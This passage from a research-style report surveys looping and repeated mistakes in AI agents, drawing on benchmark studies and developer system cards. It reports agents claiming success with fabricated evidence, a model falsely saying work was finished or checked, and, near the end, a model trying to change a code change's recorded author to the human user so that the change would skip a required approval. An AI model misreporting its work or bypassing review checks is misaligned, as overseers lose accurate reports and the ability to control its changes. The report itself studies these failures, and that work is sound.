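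In OSWorld, clicks made up about half of the looped actions for most of the agents, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents often missed the right part of the screen. Such an agent may have identified its next step and still repeat an action that has no effect, much as poor vision may have kept Claude in Victory Road. The program treats two screenshots as the same state if an image model rates them as nearly identical, so it could also miss a small but important change, such as a newly ticked box.

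Text tasks can also reveal repeats that the Loop Ratio leaves out. In CodeGym, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeats calls that it may have first made many steps earlier. These repeats don't show that looping has increased since the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the tasks and the definition both differ.

### Coding agents and their harnesses

Many coding agent runs are public, but it is hard to find a trend in them. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that earlier studies often gave each harness a different model. One study compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3 in a harness called Prometheus, so any difference in behaviour could come from either the model or the harness.

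*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) allows fairer comparisons because it uses 9,374 attempts at the same 500 software-repair tasks, by 19 agents built from 14 models and eight harnesses. Agents that shared a model overlapped much more in which tasks they solved than agents that shared a harness. The differences between harnesses also shrank with each generation of models.

In one pair of runs, GPT-4 and a better model, Claude 4 Sonnet, were asked to fix a single line of code that made a program lose decimal places. Both used the SWE-agent harness. GPT-4 found the right file, but its repeated edits produced 28 syntax errors, and it never ran the project's tests. Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. The runs were almost the same length, at 36 and 37 actions, so comparing step counts would not have revealed the difference.

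The researchers chose this single task as an illustration and did not count repeated mistakes across all the runs. Their main result is about which tasks an agent solves, so it doesn't show that repetition declined, though it makes the model a more likely source of any decline. The harness can still make a large difference for a particular model. In *Failure as a Process*, a study of command-line tasks by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19% of the tasks in one harness and 40% in another.

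### Varied retries and false beliefs

Immediate exact repeats have probably become rarer in the strongest models. METR's count suggests this, as do the near-zero Loop Ratios of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least for text environments with the history intact. No comparable series of measurements seems to exist for varied retries or persistent false beliefs. Better results in Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging but don't show how quickly agents drop a wrong idea.

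Zhao and colleagues provide the best snapshot of these less visible failures. They studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the two models that almost never looped in TIDE. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each run and decided on the final ones. The annotators marked the decisive error, which the agent typically made at about step 7, and the point after which it never got back on course. They then recorded what the agent mostly did for the rest of the run:

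| Main behaviour after that point | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could no longer change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem means the agent knew something was wrong but kept trying fixes based on a mistaken diagnosis, which is close to a varied retry. It wasted more steps than any other behaviour, and together with repeating the same approach, it accounts for 39% of the failed runs and 68% of the wasted steps. Many of these retries would not count in the Loop Ratio because the agent changed its commands or files.

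Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common decisive error, at 30.7% of failed runs. Many of these assumptions were ordinary mistakes, made before the agent had seen any evidence against them. Continuing despite contrary evidence was a separate category and accounted for only 4.1%. But these categories describe how each failure began, so they don't show how many of the assumptions agents kept after seeing evidence against them.

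In one published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro misread an error and then repeated the exact command that had caused it. It had to create a shared folder, and its command failed with "sudo: not found". The agent concluded that it lacked permission, but the error meant only that `sudo`, a program for running commands with administrator rights, was not installed. In the run as the paper prints it, the agent wrote that it would try without `sudo`, then ran the same command with `sudo` still in it and got the same error. It eventually created the folder in the wrong place and checked the permissions there. So a Loop Ratio close to zero in puzzles doesn't rule out repeated failed commands in other tasks.

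Zhao and colleagues do not report the behaviours for each model, so we can't tell how much the strongest ones contributed. They do report how often each model's decisive error came from ignoring, forgetting or misreading information, or from assuming something without checking. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, such errors caused 57% to 64% of failures, depending on the harness.

The same study has evidence that these models can learn from an error. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Successful and failed runs contained visible error signals about equally often, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because, in failed runs, the annotators counted only responses made before the run was beyond recovery. That point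 often came before the first visible error signal, so agents in successful runs had much longer to respond.

### Giving up early and other newer failures

A model may loop less partly because it quits more readily, as happened when researchers trained Qwen3-8B to avoid repeats in CodeGym. METR's figures suggest this might also be true of o1, but they don't confirm it.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, examined 6,390 transcripts from tests of agents and also reports that several agents gave up on difficult tasks at a high rate. About 30% of those agents' messages said in some form that the task could not be solved with the information provided. The result doesn't show whether giving up has become more common. Giving up can also be right, as it was for the agents in ImpasseBench that faced a permanent barrier.

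Developers' reports on their newest models now devote more space to other problems than to repeated mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards, includes sections on lazy investigation, overconfidence and the motives behind stopping early. None of its section headings mentions loops or repeated actions. Loops may have become rare, or Anthropic may just consider the other problems more serious.

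The card also covers 886 sessions in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 for everyday work. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, Anthropic had Claude search the sessions for mistakes that a competent employee would not make, and people then sorted the results into six patterns. The most common pattern was stating an unverified guess as fact, which Mythos 5 did 41 times. It also claimed 16 times that work was finished or checked when it was not.

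In another of the six patterns, Mythos 5 sometimes repeated a behaviour even though the correction was in its memory or the user had pointed out the problem several times. The commentary gives no count for this pattern, but one of its cases shows the same kind of mistake returning in a different form. Mythos 5 was monitoring a software release and reported that everything was healthy after checking only one type of error. After the fault was discovered, it underestimated the number of affected requests by a factor of about 20. It then blamed the release for an alert that had gone off three and a half minutes before the release began. The user had to question its claims three times in one review.

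These claims were all different, so a program that looks for repeated actions would find nothing. Mythos 5 made each claim without checking the evidence, and correcting one did not stop it from making another.

Newer agents may also go too far to get past an obstacle. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online post, quotes Anthropic as saying that an earlier model in the series seldom failed, but that its most worrying failures generally involved reckless measures to complete a difficult task. In one case, Mythos 5 needed two approvals for a code change because an agent had written it, so it tried to change the recorded author to the human user, which would have reduced the requirement to one. An older agent might have kept submitting the same request instead of trying to bypass the safety check.

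Anthropic selected these sessions because something had gone wrong in them. Without a matching search through an older model's sessions, we can't tell whether such failures are becoming more common or are just easier to see because there are fewer loops.
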